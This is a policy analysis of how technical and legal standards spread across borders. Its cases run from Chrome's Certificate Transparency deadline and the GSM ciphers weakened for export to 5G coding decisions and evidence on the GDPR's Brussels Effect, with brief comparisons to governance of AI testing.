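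Google used its browser, Chrome, to make certificate logging compulsory. It first required logging for some certificates, and for all new ones from Symantec after that certificate authority issued certificates improperly. It then announced a general deadline of October 2017, which it moved to April 2018 after meeting certificate authorities and log operators. According to *Chrome Requires CT After April 2018* (2018), by the certificate authority Entrust, the final rule covered all certificates issued after 30 April, and older ones could stay in use until they expired. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, explains that Google did not apply the rule to every site at once because that would have risked breaking large numbers of websites.

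Google's *Certificate Transparency* states that if a certificate issued after the deadline lacks proof of logging, Chrome blocks the connection and shows the visitor a full-page warning. An authority does not violate Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* by issuing an unlogged certificate, but the certificate it sells to the customer will not work for most visitors.

AWS (2018) announced that Amazon's certificate service would log all new and renewed certificates by default from 24 April, six days before Chrome's deadline. Customers could opt out, but AWS warned that Chrome would then show errors. According to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*, virtually all publicly trusted authorities now log by default. Apple brought in a similar requirement later in 2018, and Mozilla's Firefox followed in 2025. According to PortSwigger's *Researchers review CT adoption and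 pitfalls at this year's IEEE Symposium*, Chrome security engineer Emily Stark said that users had hardly noticed the change.

Every part of the gatekeeper condition, p × v > c, favoured Google. The chance of detection, p, was close to 1, because software checked the certificate when someone visited the site. The value of access, v, was most of a certificate authority's business, since few sites would pay for a certificate that Chrome refused. The cost, c, was modest. No Chinese or Brazilian authority could avoid the rule by citing its own country's law, and Google had no reason to limit the protection to certain countries.

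The same power let Google make other companies depend on its own service. In *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, Ristić (2022) explains that Chrome at first required every certificate to appear in at least one Google-run log because few other logs existed. Google dropped that requirement only in April 2022, after developing another way to check that log operators were honest. Chrome still requires timestamps from at least two separate log operators.

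### The growth of HTTPS

HTTPS, the encrypted form of a web connection, depends on certificates. When the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, about 39 percent of the pages that Firefox users loaded came over HTTPS. The share rose to 58 percent in mid-2017 and 81 percent in early 2020.

This growth is harder to credit to a gatekeeper alone. Let's Encrypt gave certificates away and automated their installation, so a small site's costs fell nearly to nothing. Google had used HTTPS as a minor factor in search rankings since 2014, and Chrome began to mark every unencrypted page "Not secure" in July 2018. In *HTTPS in the real world*, DeBlasio describes leading a Chrome team that worked in part to increase HTTPS adoption. But 19 of the 42 percentage points came before mid-2017, a year before Chrome marked all unencrypted pages. Lower costs and pressure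 from the browser probably reinforced each other, since a browser can more easily press sites to adopt something that is free.

### Protections that nobody insists on

DNSSEC protects the internet's naming system. When someone types a web address, a computer called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address. An attacker who tampers with the answer can send the person to the wrong machine. With DNSSEC, the owner of a name signs its records, and the resolver checks the signature. The system's operators signed its top level in 2010, so the full chain of signatures has been available for somewhat longer than Certificate Transparency has existed.

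Adoption has been much lower. By 2024, according to measurements by APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, only about a third of internet users relied on resolvers that checked signatures. Only about one in twenty .com names had a signature to check. Domain owners and resolver operators each had little reason to act while the other did not, because a signature protects only visitors whose resolvers check it, and a resolver that checks rarely finds one. A mistake in signing can also make a site unreachable.

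No large browser broke this deadlock by refusing unsigned names, and one that did so today would cut its users off from most of the web. Financial incentives have worked in some places. The registries for the Dutch and Swedish national domains, .nl and .se, gave discounts for signed names, and more than half of .nl names are now signed. In the earlier inequality, the discount covers the cost C, and a registry can offer it without persuading the rest of the world.

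Secure routing has done better. Networks tell one another which internet addresses they can deliver to, and for most of the internet's history they accepted these announcements without checking them. A false announcement, accidental or deliberate, can divert or block traffic for millions of people. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement of which network may announce it, so that other networks can discard conflicting announcements. In May 2024, after more than a decade of deployment, signed statements covered half of the routes in IPv4, the older and still larger address system, according to NIST's monitor.

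Large carriers explain part of the difference. Around 2019 and 2020, several of the biggest, including AT&T, began to discard announcements that contradict a signed statement, which gave address holders a better reason to sign. This is a weak form of gatekeeping, though, because the carriers still accept announcements for which no statement exists. A holder who does nothing stays connected, whereas an authority that did nothing under Chrome's rule lost its market. The half of all routes that are signed are also not fully protected, because a signature helps only where the networks along the way check it.

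### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Comparing two browser privacy signals, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, comes close to a controlled comparison of a committee and a law. Each signal is a single digit that the browser sends with each page request. They differ mainly in what happens to a website that ignores them.

Privacy researchers proposed Do Not Track in 2009, and the main browsers soon added it. In 2011, the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, set up a group of browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates to define what a site should do on receiving the signal. They could not agree on what counted as tracking. Microsoft switched the signal on by default in Internet Explorer in 2012, and advertisers replied that it no longer expressed the user's choice. Most sites ignored the signal. A 2013 California law only required sites to disclose how they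 responded, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal. The group closed in January 2019 without producing a standard that the industry would follow. Apple removed the signal from Safari that year, partly because sites could use the setting itself to help identify people.

Global Privacy Control, a signal introduced in 2020, asks sites not to sell or share a visitor's personal data. California law had recently created the right to opt out in this way, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a valid request. In August 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of failing to process the signal, among other things. Other states, including Colorado and Connecticut, have since required businesses to honour such signals.

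The law has raised compliance well above what Do Not Track achieved, but compliance is still not general. Sebastian Zimmeck's research group, which helped to create the signal, crawled more than 11,000 websites in 2023 and 2024. Among those that appeared to fall under California's rule, fewer than half fully registered the visitor's choice. Unlike Chrome, which can test every certificate, a regulator has to find violations one company at a time. Companies can also limit the benefit to visitors from states with such laws, so the signal may spread worldwide without protecting people elsewhere. Part of the improvement over Do Not Track may come from a clearer request, because "do not sell or share my data" is less open to dispute than "do not track me".

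Chrome had the same reach here as in the certificate case, but Google's revenue depended on advertising, and Chrome had not built in Global Privacy Control by the time California acted again. In October 2025, the state passed a law requiring browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027. Legislators could thus compel Google to support a norm that it had little commercial reason to spread.

### Where AI differs from the web

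Chrome's success depended on software being able to check, in a fraction of a second, whether a certificate carries valid timestamps. No comparable check exists for dangerous-capability testing. A cloud company or app store could ask an AI developer for a signed test report, but the signature would not show that the testers had tried hard or that the model had behaved normally during the test. The cloud company or app store could therefore enforce little beyond the existence of a report.

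AI developers also have more to lose from testing than certificate authorities do from logging. An authority can still sell a certificate it has logged, but an honest test of an AI model may show that the company should delay the release. The firms with enough power to insist on testing also often have a financial interest in the models being tested. Most of the certificate authorities that Google disciplined through its browser were other companies. In AI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers on which models run, and they also develop models themselves or own large stakes in companies that do.

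The victims also differ. A browser maker that keeps people off false banking sites protects its own users, but a person harmed by a biological weapon may never have used the model that helped to make it. Customers may therefore put little pressure on a gatekeeper to require tests for that danger. Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines, also work without the approval of a gatekeeper that controls only hosted services, much as unsigned domain names work without DNSSEC.

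Labels on AI-generated images fit the web cases better. A browser or social network can check a cryptographic label automatically, but a missing label is harder to act on. Google could refuse unlogged certificates because it gave a limited number of certificate authorities a deadline for making every new certificate comply. Nobody can set such a deadline for every camera and image generator, and until most genuine pictures carry a label, a platform that rejected unlabelled ones would mainly reject real photographs.

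## Mobile telephone standards from GSM to 5G

The internet protocols spread while most governments backed their rival, but governments supported GSM, Europe's digital mobile telephone standard, from the start. They provided radio frequencies, committed buyers and a committee to maintain the standard. By December 2000, GSM had 440 million of the world's 637 million digital subscribers, many of them in countries outside the reach of European law. Some of those countries also received an encryption system that European experts had designed to be weak enough for export.

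### How Europe made GSM

In the early 1980s, Western Europe had nine competing analogue mobile systems, and a phone bought in one country was usually useless in the next. In 1982, CEPT, the association of European postal and telephone administrations, set up a group to write a single digital standard. Most of CEPT's members were state monopolies that favoured national suppliers. *3G Mobile Licensing Policy*, Selian's case study for the ITU, describes the dispute that followed. By February 1987, the Scandinavian countries had persuaded nearly everyone to adopt a narrow-band radio design that Ericsson and Nokia had invested in. France and West Germany, whose manufacturers had invested in a wide-band design, held out for that instead. CEPT could decide only by unanimity. The French, West German, Italian and British governments settled the dispute in May, largely in favour of the narrow-band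 design.

In June 1987, *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1987) required member states to reserve certain frequencies for a pan-European digital service by 1 January 1991. The service had to follow "a common specification" and let users of one country's network use the others. The directive did not name GSM or describe the technology. In September, operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum of understanding that committed them to GSM and to a launch date. Manufacturers could then develop equipment knowing that there would be buyers for it and frequencies for it to use.

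In 1989, CEPT handed the specifications to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a new body in which manufacturers had equal standing with operators and administrations. Selian credits this change with speeding up the work. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003) point out in *Standards in wireless telephone networks* that ETSI required 71 percent of the vote for agreement and weighted each company's vote by its European turnover. This weighting gave European manufacturers more votes than the others.

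The first GSM network opened in Finland in 1991, and seven more countries followed in 1992. EU rules required member states to license competing operators, which helped turn a business service into a mass-market one. GSM had only about a million users in 1993, but the Australian company Telstra had already joined the operators' agreement. By June 1995, the agreement had 156 members, serving 12 million customers in 86 countries.

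As sales grew, equipment became cheaper, and Ericsson and Nokia used their experience in Europe to sell networks elsewhere. In 1997, GSM reached 44 million customers, or 28 percent of the world's mobile market. Western Europe's share of GSM subscribers fell from 66 percent at the end of that year to 56 percent at the end of 2000, although the number of subscribers there grew more than fivefold. The ITU figures that Selian gives show that GSM spread unevenly.

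| Market and date | GSM | CDMA | TDMA | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1999 | 89% | not listed | not listed | 11% |
| Africa, 1999 | 88% | not listed | not listed | 12% |
| Asia-Pacific, 1999 | 35% | 14% | 3% | 48% |
| North America, 1999 | 4% | 9% | 27% | 60% |
| Latin America, 1999 | 1% | 5% | 39% | 55% |
| World, digital only, December 2000 | 69% | 13% | 10% | 8% |

CDMA and TDMA were digital standards from the United States. Most of the "other" subscribers in the Americas still had analogue phones, and the 8 percent in the last row used Japan's domestic standard.

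### The United States and Japan

The United States had a single analogue standard in the 1980s, but its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, chose not to impose a digital one. When it auctioned new frequencies from December 1994, buyers could use them for any recognised technology. By the time the first auction ended in March 1995, every country in Europe had at least one GSM operator. The United States also already had a cheap and reliable wired telephone network, which *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) gives as another reason for the American delay.

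Competition between standards did less harm than one might expect from the economics of network effects. As Gandal and colleagues point out, a caller on one American network could ring people on all the others, because the operators had connected their systems. Compatibility mattered mainly for roaming and the cost of equipment, so the market had less reason to settle on one standard. CDMA, developed by the American company Qualcomm, survived despite GSM's early lead. In about 2003, according to The Register, American operators using GSM together held 38 percent of the market, and the two main CDMA operators held 34 percent.

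CDMA's survival also affected the next generation, because both main third-generation (3G) standards, including the one Europe chose, used coding methods derived from CDMA. Europe's mandate had helped GSM win its own generation, but a market without a mandate had kept in use the technique that later replaced GSM's radio design. Cabral and Salant argue in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* that a single standard weakens companies' incentive to invest in research, because each can benefit from what the others spend.

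Japan let its largest operator, NTT DoCoMo, define a national standard called PDC. By December 2000, PDC had 51 million subscribers, all in Japan. *The Co-Evolution of Technology and Methods of Standard Setting*, by Funk, explains that Japanese manufacturers came to feel that the country's own standards had isolated them from the world market. In the mid-1990s, the government told DoCoMo to adopt or create a global standard for the next generation.

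DoCoMo proposed its own radio design, W-CDMA. Ericsson and Nokia agreed to support it because they feared that Europe might choose Qualcomm's technology, for which they sold no network equipment. In return, DoCoMo agreed that the new standard would use GSM's network interface. ETSI accepted W-CDMA in January 1998. Japan had failed to export a complete system, but this compromise got its radio design into a global standard.

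### Committees select, markets spread

*Market- and committee-based mechanisms* (Funk and Methe, 2001) proposed a hybrid model of this history. A government or committee first selects a standard for a large country or region. This immediately raises the forecast number of users there, and other countries adopt the standard because of that forecast, before the users appear. Governments can raise the forecast further by licensing competing operators and opening the standard to any manufacturer. *Market and Committee Mechanisms in Setting Global Standards* (Funk, 2002) attributes adoption by other countries to increasing returns to scale, meaning that costs fall as sales rise.

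A simple calculation shows why the forecast matters. Suppose that a range of phones costs 200 million to develop and each phone then costs 50 to make. (These figures are invented.) If manufacturers expect to sell N million phones, the cost of each is

50 + 200/N

In a country with 1 million buyers, a phone built to a national standard would cost 250. If the country instead joined a region that already has 20 million buyers, the price would fall below 60. In a country with 100 million buyers, a phone would cost 52 under a national standard and about 51.70 if the country joined the region. Small countries therefore have a strong reason to adopt the region's standard, while a large country loses little by keeping its own.

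GSM fits this model well. Telstra signed up while the standard had few users, and small markets in Africa adopted it almost completely. The analogue generation fits too. According to Funk, more than 80 percent of the world's subscribers at the end of 1986 used the Scandinavian standard, the American one or a variant of it. The Scandinavian and American standards were open to competing manufacturers, while the closed national systems of Germany, France, Italy and Japan grew slowly.

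CDMA is harder to explain, because it initially lacked government backing comparable to GSM's, yet had 82 million subscribers by December 2000. South Korea's decision to make it the national standard in the mid-1990s helped, as the model would predict, but American operators also chose it without a government mandate.

Japan's experience shows a weakness in the model. A large, rich country selected one standard and no other country followed. Funk and Methe can explain this by DoCoMo's control over PDC, which made the standard less open. However, their model has several variables and only a handful of standards to test them on, so it can explain most outcomes after the event. GSM also had an early start, since its networks were running before American operators had their new licences. The history is stronger evidence that GSM spread abroad because of its scale than it is for any forecast of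 which regional standard will win.

Wiegmann and colleagues credit governments and committees with making GSM. They attribute the worldwide contest between digital standards to governments and markets, and the contest within the United States to markets and committees. The balance between governments, committees and markets changed as GSM moved from specification to sale.

### The encryption that came with GSM

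A GSM phone encrypts the radio link to the nearest base station so that people nearby can't listen in. The standard's first cipher, A5/1, dates from 1988 and 1989. Four engineers who worked on GSM later told the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten that British negotiators had pressed for weak encryption. According to The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014), Thomas Haug, one of GSM's main architects, said a British delegate told him the secret services wanted to eavesdrop more easily. The engineers had wanted a 128-bit key, but Jan Arild Audestad of Norway's Telenor recalled that the British demanded 48 bits.

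*Vulnerability by Design in Mobile Network Security* (Jøsang, Miralabé and Dallot, 2015) recounts that West Germany wanted stronger encryption to protect its calls from East German spies. It puts the compromise key length at 56 bits, while Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK* puts it at 54. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so either length was much weaker than the original proposal. The engineers recalled these events about 25 years later, but they agreed on the main point.

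The origin of the second cipher, A5/2, is better documented. As operators outside Europe took an interest in GSM, export controls on encryption threatened to hinder its adoption there. ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996) records that the GSM operators' group decided to develop a cipher for export. The group gave the task to ETSI's security experts, who worked from November 1992 to March 1993. One requirement was that the export controls of several European countries permit the cipher's use. Six national authorities confirmed that the cipher was suitable.

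The operators' policy of March 1993 based each country's access to GSM encryption on its alliances. Members of CEPT could use A5/1, as could full members of COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War. Operators in most other countries would get A5/2. Some countries under embargo could have GSM only with its encryption permanently disabled. ETSI's experts declared A5/2 suitable to protect against eavesdropping, but kept the cipher and their evaluation secret, so buyers could not check this claim.

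In 1999, researchers published both ciphers, A5/1 and A5/2, after reverse-engineering them from a phone. Wagner (2003), a cryptographer who had studied them, wrote to a cryptography mailing list that A5/2 was about as strong as the older DES cipher with a 17-bit key. A 17-bit key has about 131,000 possible values, which a computer can try almost instantly. He estimated the strength of A5/1 at about 40 bits.

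A team of Israeli cryptographers showed in 2003 that A5/2 also endangered people whose operators never used it, because phones generated the same key for A5/1 and A5/2. An attacker could record a call protected by A5/1, later trick the phone into using A5/2, recover the key and decrypt the recording. The only remedy was to remove A5/2 from phones everywhere.

Withdrawing the A5/2 cipher took until 2007. A paper submitted to 3GPP, the international body that had taken over the GSM specifications, proposed a deadline of the end of 2005 and noted that export permission for A5/1 had already been granted. Osmocom's *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support* traces the delays through meeting reports. In July 2006, some manufacturers were still reluctant to remove A5/2 because operators used it, mainly in North America, where the 1993 policy had allowed A5/1 all along. The operators' association argued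 that A5/2 was no better than having no encryption. Some operators worried that without A5/2 customers would see a warning on their screens, but operators could turn the warning off. FreeCalypso's copy of the change records shows that a proposal to remove A5/2 from new phones failed in late 2006, and a new proposal to prohibit it followed in August 2007.

A5/1 has lasted much longer. 3GPP published a stronger replacement, A5/3, in 2002, but five years later almost no network equipment supported it. Researchers demonstrated a practical attack on A5/1 in about 2010. For *A5/1 is in the Air* (2025), Koch, Nettersheim and colleagues recorded more than 565,000 messages from base stations around Bonn that set which cipher phones would use. Between December 2024 and March 2025, one of Germany's three largest operators chose A5/1 in about 54 percent of these messages, another in 16 percent and the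 third in 3 percent. Old phones and sensors may account for much of this, and the sample covers one region, but the cipher was still in regular use more than 35 years after its design.

GSM shows how a security property can spread with a product that people choose for other reasons. An operator in Cairo or Mumbai bought GSM for its price, range of phones and roaming, and the encryption came with it. The flaw was then hard to repair because new phones and base stations had to work with old ones. Like A5/2, the 1998 mobile data cipher GEA-1 was weak. ETSI later acknowledged the weakness, and researchers traced the cipher's 40-bit security to export rules, as Vice's *Bombshell Report Finds Phone Network Encryption Was Deliberately Weakened* reports.

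### WAPI

The Wi-Fi industry replaced its first security system, WEP, much faster. Jøsang and colleagues note that WEP appeared in 1999 and had been replaced by 2004. China tried to use the interval to establish an alternative.

WAPI was a Chinese national standard for authenticating and encrypting Wi-Fi connections. In 2003, the government announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold in China would have to use it, with a final deadline of June 2004. China had a real security argument, because WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption standard, was flawed. But WAPI relied on a secret cipher, which the government disclosed only to a small group of Chinese companies, and a foreign manufacturer would have had to share its designs with one of them to sell in China.

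The US government objected that the rule was a barrier to trade. In March 2004, the secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote to the Chinese leadership about it, and Intel said it would not meet the deadline. In April, China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

China then submitted WAPI to ISO, where it competed with 802.11i, the fix for Wi-Fi written by US-based engineers at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Manufacturers were already building 802.11i into their products. In 2006, ISO's national members approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China appealed without success, tried again in 2009 and withdrew its proposal in 2011.

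From 2009, Chinese regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and foreign manufacturers, including Apple, added it. China's control of its own market put WAPI into phones, but most people kept connecting to ordinary Wi-Fi networks with standard Wi-Fi security.

China had more success when it offered a cipher as an option. In 2011, 3GPP added the Chinese cipher ZUC to the fourth-generation (4G) standard, alongside two others. Jøsang and colleagues describe ZUC as specific to Chinese networks. Foreign operators had little reason to oppose it because they did not have to use it.

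### TD-SCDMA

TD-SCDMA was a more ambitious project, a 3G standard that the state-owned company Datang developed with the German manufacturer Siemens. The ITU accepted it in 2000 as one of several 3G designs. The Chinese government reserved frequencies for it, funded its development and delayed all 3G licences while the technology matured. In January 2009, the government assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the world's largest operator by subscribers, and gave the two foreign standards to China Mobile's smaller rivals.

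By then, W-CDMA networks had been running for more than seven years, and scale had lowered their suppliers' costs. China Mobile had to subsidise the development of TD-SCDMA phones, and Apple did not sell an iPhone for its network until January 2014. China Mobile still had about 190 million 3G customers by the end of 2013, roughly a quarter of its total, but no major operator abroad built a commercial TD-SCDMA network.

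Wiegmann and colleagues class both TD-SCDMA and GSM as the work of governments and committees, so something else must explain their different results. GSM gave foreign operators a digital system when few had one, whereas adopting TD-SCDMA meant giving up a cheaper system that already worked. In the calculation above, manufacturers can make phones for 52 when a new standard has 100 million buyers, but this attracts nobody if phones for an established standard sell for 51 and work with the equipment that operators already own.

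In the next generation, China's investment did contribute to a standard used abroad. Chinese companies and foreign manufacturers developed TD-LTE together in 3GPP. Like TD-SCDMA, this version of 4G sends and receives on the same frequency at different times. It shared most of its design with the other version of 4G, and operators in Japan, India and the United States adopted it.

### How 3GPP settled the coding of 5G

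3GPP began in 1998 as a partnership of regional standards bodies to develop a 3G successor to GSM. Its seven partners now come from Europe, the United States, China, India, South Korea and Japan, which has two. Companies join through one of these bodies and send engineers to working groups. A company that wants a particular design submits a document, usually with simulation results, and the group looks for a version that no member will keep opposing. The rules also allow a proposal to pass with 71 percent of the vote, but groups seldom vote. The partners then publish the finished specifications as their own standards.

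In 2016, the group responsible for 5G's radio link had to choose error-correcting codes for it. A radio signal picks up noise, so the transmitter adds extra bits that let the receiver detect and correct errors. Earlier generations had used turbo codes, which were hard to decode at the speeds planned for 5G.

Qualcomm, Samsung and several others favoured low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which the American engineer Robert Gallager invented in about 1960. Receivers can do much of the decoding in parallel, and chipmakers had experience with LDPC codes from Wi-Fi. Huawei led support for polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan introduced in 2008. Polar codes had strong mathematical guarantees and performed well on short messages, but nobody had yet used them in a large commercial system. Some companies wanted to keep turbo codes.

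At a meeting in Lisbon in October, the group chose LDPC for large blocks of user data. Huawei and its allies then sought polar codes for short blocks. In Reno in November, the group chose LDPC for all user data and polar codes for control messages, such as those that tell a phone when to transmit. Each camp got part of the standard, and every 5G phone needs both codes.

Companies from the same country did not always support the same code. Lenovo, a Chinese company, backed LDPC in an earlier round before supporting polar codes in Reno. When this became widely known in China in 2018, people online accused the company of disloyalty, and its founder publicly defended the decision. Companies had their own reasons for their choices, including their patents and experience making chips. But Chinese operators and manufacturers made up such a large part of the 5G market that a settlement they all rejected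 would have been risky for everyone else.

This outcome fits a choice between technical designs, because every company would rather have its second choice than a divided market. Security requirements in 5G were less firm. Equipment must support concealing a subscriber's permanent identity and encrypting phone traffic, but operators may leave both functions off, so a network can comply fully with the specification without giving its customers these protections.

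### What counts of patents and contributions measure

People often judge who controls 5G by counting patents. In counts from around 2020, Huawei usually ranks first, with roughly 15 percent of the patent families that companies had declared essential to the standard. A family is a group of patents on the same invention in different countries, and a patent is essential if nobody can build a compliant product without using it.

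Companies make these declarations themselves, and ETSI, which keeps the main database, does not check whether they are right. A company has good reason to declare too much, because a large portfolio helps in licensing talks and leaving out a patent can cause legal trouble later. In 2005, David Goodman and Robert Myers had reviewers examine declared 3G patents, and the reviewers judged only about a fifth of the patent families essential. A count of declared patents also gives a minor feature the same weight as a method that every phone uses constantly.

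Counts of documents submitted to 3GPP have a similar problem. Suppose one company submits 1,000 documents and the group accepts 300, mostly small corrections, while another submits 50 and the group accepts 10, including the basic design of the radio signal. The second company has had more effect on the standard despite its lower counts. Acceptance rates don't solve this, because a company can raise its rate by proposing what everyone already wants. To measure a company's influence, we would need to know what the group would have chosen without it.

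The counts do show capacity. China had no part in the original GSM agreement, but by 2016 its companies could send many engineers to 3GPP, test competing designs and assemble a coalition. Patents also bring income and bargaining power. But neither measure shows that a company can make foreign operators follow a safety practice. A patent owner can charge for an invention that operators use, but cannot make them switch on an optional protection.

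### What a large home market can do

A large home market can sustain a standard without foreign users, as Japan's did for PDC and China's did for TD-SCDMA. It can also give its companies a place in negotiations over the next standard. DoCoMo's radio design, China's work on TD-LTE and Huawei's polar codes all became common abroad after their backers accepted a shared standard that included other companies' technology.

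Home demand did not make foreigners adopt a complete system when they already had a cheaper one, and it could not protect WAPI from countries whose companies China also needed as suppliers. Europe succeeded with GSM under unusually good conditions. Its market was large, the standard was open to foreign manufacturers, and most countries had not yet built digital networks. Once GSM was established, Europe also had less need for rules that excluded other systems. A later version of the Council of the European Communities directive opened the reserved frequencies to other systems that could coexist with GSM, and member states had until May 2010 to update their national laws.

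A safety practice would gain most from this kind of spread if its designers built it into the common specification and switched it on by default before operators bought the equipment. Correcting the specification later can be difficult. Manufacturers kept the A5/2 cipher in their phones because some operators still used it, even after export permission had been granted and the operators' association wanted the cipher removed.

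## How a law spreads through companies that sell abroad

Operators outside Europe adopted GSM by choice, but EU law can affect people abroad even if nobody there asked for it. A company that has to change its product for Europeans may sell the changed version everywhere, because one version is cheaper to run than two. When companies apply a foreign rule in places where it does not bind them, the rule has spread de facto. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who introduced the term "Brussels Effect" in a 2012 article and developed it in a 2020 book, set out when to expect this kind of spread.

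### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argued that a jurisdiction can set rules for the world by itself if five conditions hold. Its market must be large enough that foreign companies would rather obey than leave. It needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials with the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. Its rules must be strict, because a company that meets the strictest rule will usually meet the laxer ones too. The targets of the rules must be inelastic, meaning that they cannot move out of the regulator's reach. A bank can book a trade in another financial centre, but a company that sells to consumers in Spain cannot move those consumers elsewhere. The company's production or conduct must also be non-divisible, meaning that it cannot or will not run a separate version for each market.

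Market size, capacity, strictness and inelasticity can make a company obey a rule in Europe. The rule extends to everyone else when the company's conduct is non-divisible, meaning that the company can't follow a different rule elsewhere or would find it too expensive to do so. The cause can be legal, technical or economic. Legally, two large companies can't merge everywhere except in Europe, so an EU refusal stops the merger worldwide. A company may also be technically unable to separate Europeans' data from other people's. If it can, separating the data may still cost more than treating everyone as a European. Economic non-divisibility is a matter of degree, and it changes with technology and prices.

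### California's cars

California has long set stricter exhaust limits than the rest of the United States. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel, the political scientist usually credited with the phrase "California effect", described companies that lobbied for the strict rule elsewhere. A manufacturer that has already paid to meet a strict rule gains when other places adopt it, because local competitors then have to pay as well. On the usual account of the effect, carmakers built all their American cars to California's limits because running two production lines would have cost too much. But Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) that Vogel did not suggest that carmakers changed the cars they sold in states without similar rules.

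Vogel's lobbying route leads to a new law, which also binds companies that have never sold anything in California. The cost-driven route requires no new law, but it covers only companies that sell in both places, and they can reverse that choice when their costs change.

Even for cars, the evidence that companies follow the stricter law everywhere to avoid the cost of making two versions is weaker than commonly believed. In 2005, campaigners were still wondering whether carmakers would stop building two versions if several more states adopted California's rules. Frankenreiter cites January 2020 guidance from California's motor vehicle department, which said that many manufacturers still made vehicles that met the federal limits but not California's.

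### The company's choice

Suppose that a company already obeys a strict rule in the EU and is deciding whether to apply it everywhere. It will do so if

D + G > R

where D is the differentiation cost, which is what the company pays to run separate versions for different jurisdictions. G is what it gains by offering the protection elsewhere, perhaps from customers who value it or from regulators who might otherwise write rules of their own. R is the extra cost of obeying the rule outside the EU. (In the earlier inequality about testing, R stood for revenue.)

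A company might therefore treat everyone alike for two reasons. If D is large, it would like to sell a cheaper version abroad but can't do so profitably. If G is larger than R, it would offer the protection abroad even if making separate versions cost nothing. Only the first case fits the claim that Europe imposes its rules through the cost of differentiation.

Suppose a website has 10 million users in the EU and 90 million elsewhere. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) A new EU law requires it to ask before tracking people, and the site earns 0.50 less a year from each person it asks. Asking the 90 million users outside the EU as well would cost 45 million a year, so R is 45. Detecting where visitors are and maintaining a second version cost 2 million (D), and goodwill abroad is worth 3 million (G). D + G is 5, far below 45, so the company splits its service.

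A smaller site with 1 million users outside the EU would lose only 0.5 million by asking all of them. If splitting still costs 2 million, the site will give everyone the choice. So if companies comply worldwide to avoid the cost of splitting, worldwide compliance should be most common among small companies and those with mainly European customers.

Suppose an EU law requires an AI developer to leave certain records out of its training data. This makes the model slightly less useful and would lower the developer's revenue outside the EU by 30 million (R). Training a second, better model for other markets would cost 100 million (D). If G is 5 million, D + G is 105 million, which is more than R, so the developer trains one model and sells the European version everywhere. But if it could comply by spending 2 million on a filter that it switches on for European users, D + G would fall to 7 million,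 and it would split the service.

The developer could also stay out of Europe. If obeying the law for European customers costs K, selling there is worthwhile only if European profits exceed K plus the smaller of D and R − G. In the training example, if K is 10 million, the developer needs European profits of more than 35 million. A country with the same law but a market too small to yield the required profit would get no model, and its law would not protect people elsewhere.

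### American websites after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data and gives people rights over their data, including the right to have it deleted. It covers companies in the EU and companies elsewhere that target people in the EU, but generally not an American company's dealings with an American customer. Even so, Google and Facebook announced new privacy terms for users everywhere that spring, and many commentators took this as evidence of the Brussels Effect.

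Frankenreiter investigated whether other companies had done the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites, weekly where available, from late November 2017 to October 2019. The American group contained 357 of the most visited sites in the United States, excluding any run by EU companies. The European group contained 336 leading sites in Germany and the United Kingdom. He studied policies because outsiders can't see most of what companies do with personal data. A company may break its own policy, but American authorities can take action against it if it does.

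Frankenreiter first used software to measure how the texts changed. Between April and July 2018, half of the American sites added at least 10 percent new text, compared with 6 percent between the previous November and February, so the law evidently had some effect on American sites. But American policies grew by an average of 17 percent, compared with 60 percent for European ones, and 37 percent of American sites added nothing. Frankenreiter also compared 67 companies' American policies with their own European ones, which rules out differences between the kinds of company in each group as an explanation. Thirty-three of them had added noticeably more new text to their European policies. Amazon and WhatsApp, for example, rewrote their European policies and left the American ones alone.

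Counting new text can overstate the change, because a company can show everyone the same policy and still treat them differently. Pinterest's new policy listed rights such as deletion but offered them only to users in Europe. Frankenreiter therefore also used hand coding for 246 of the sites. Coders checked each site's April and October 2018 policies against nine GDPR requirements and recorded whether each promise covered everyone or only Europeans. The October results were as follows.

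| Website and customer | Average number of the nine requirements met | Sites that met more than half |
|---|---|---|
| European sites, European customers | 6.13 | 73 of 96 (76%) |
| American sites, European customers | 2.98 | 52 of 150 (35%) |
| American sites, American customers | 1.23 | 10 of 150 (7%) |

Forty-four of the 150 American sites improved their terms for Americans over those six months, while ten made them worse. But few promised Americans anything close to the full set of GDPR rights, and 58 sites gave Europeans better terms than they gave Americans.

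Frankenreiter then looked at the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users. He examined which of them offered the same terms to everyone. The share of visitors from the EU made no clear difference. Larger sites were more likely than smaller ones to offer uniform terms, which is the opposite of what we would expect if sites did so to avoid the cost of maintaining separate terms. He estimated that an online shop with a tenth of its visitors in the EU had a 24 percent chance of offering uniform terms at 22 million visits a month and a 40 percent chance at 113 million. For a dating or adult site with 22 million visits a month, his estimate was 81 percent.

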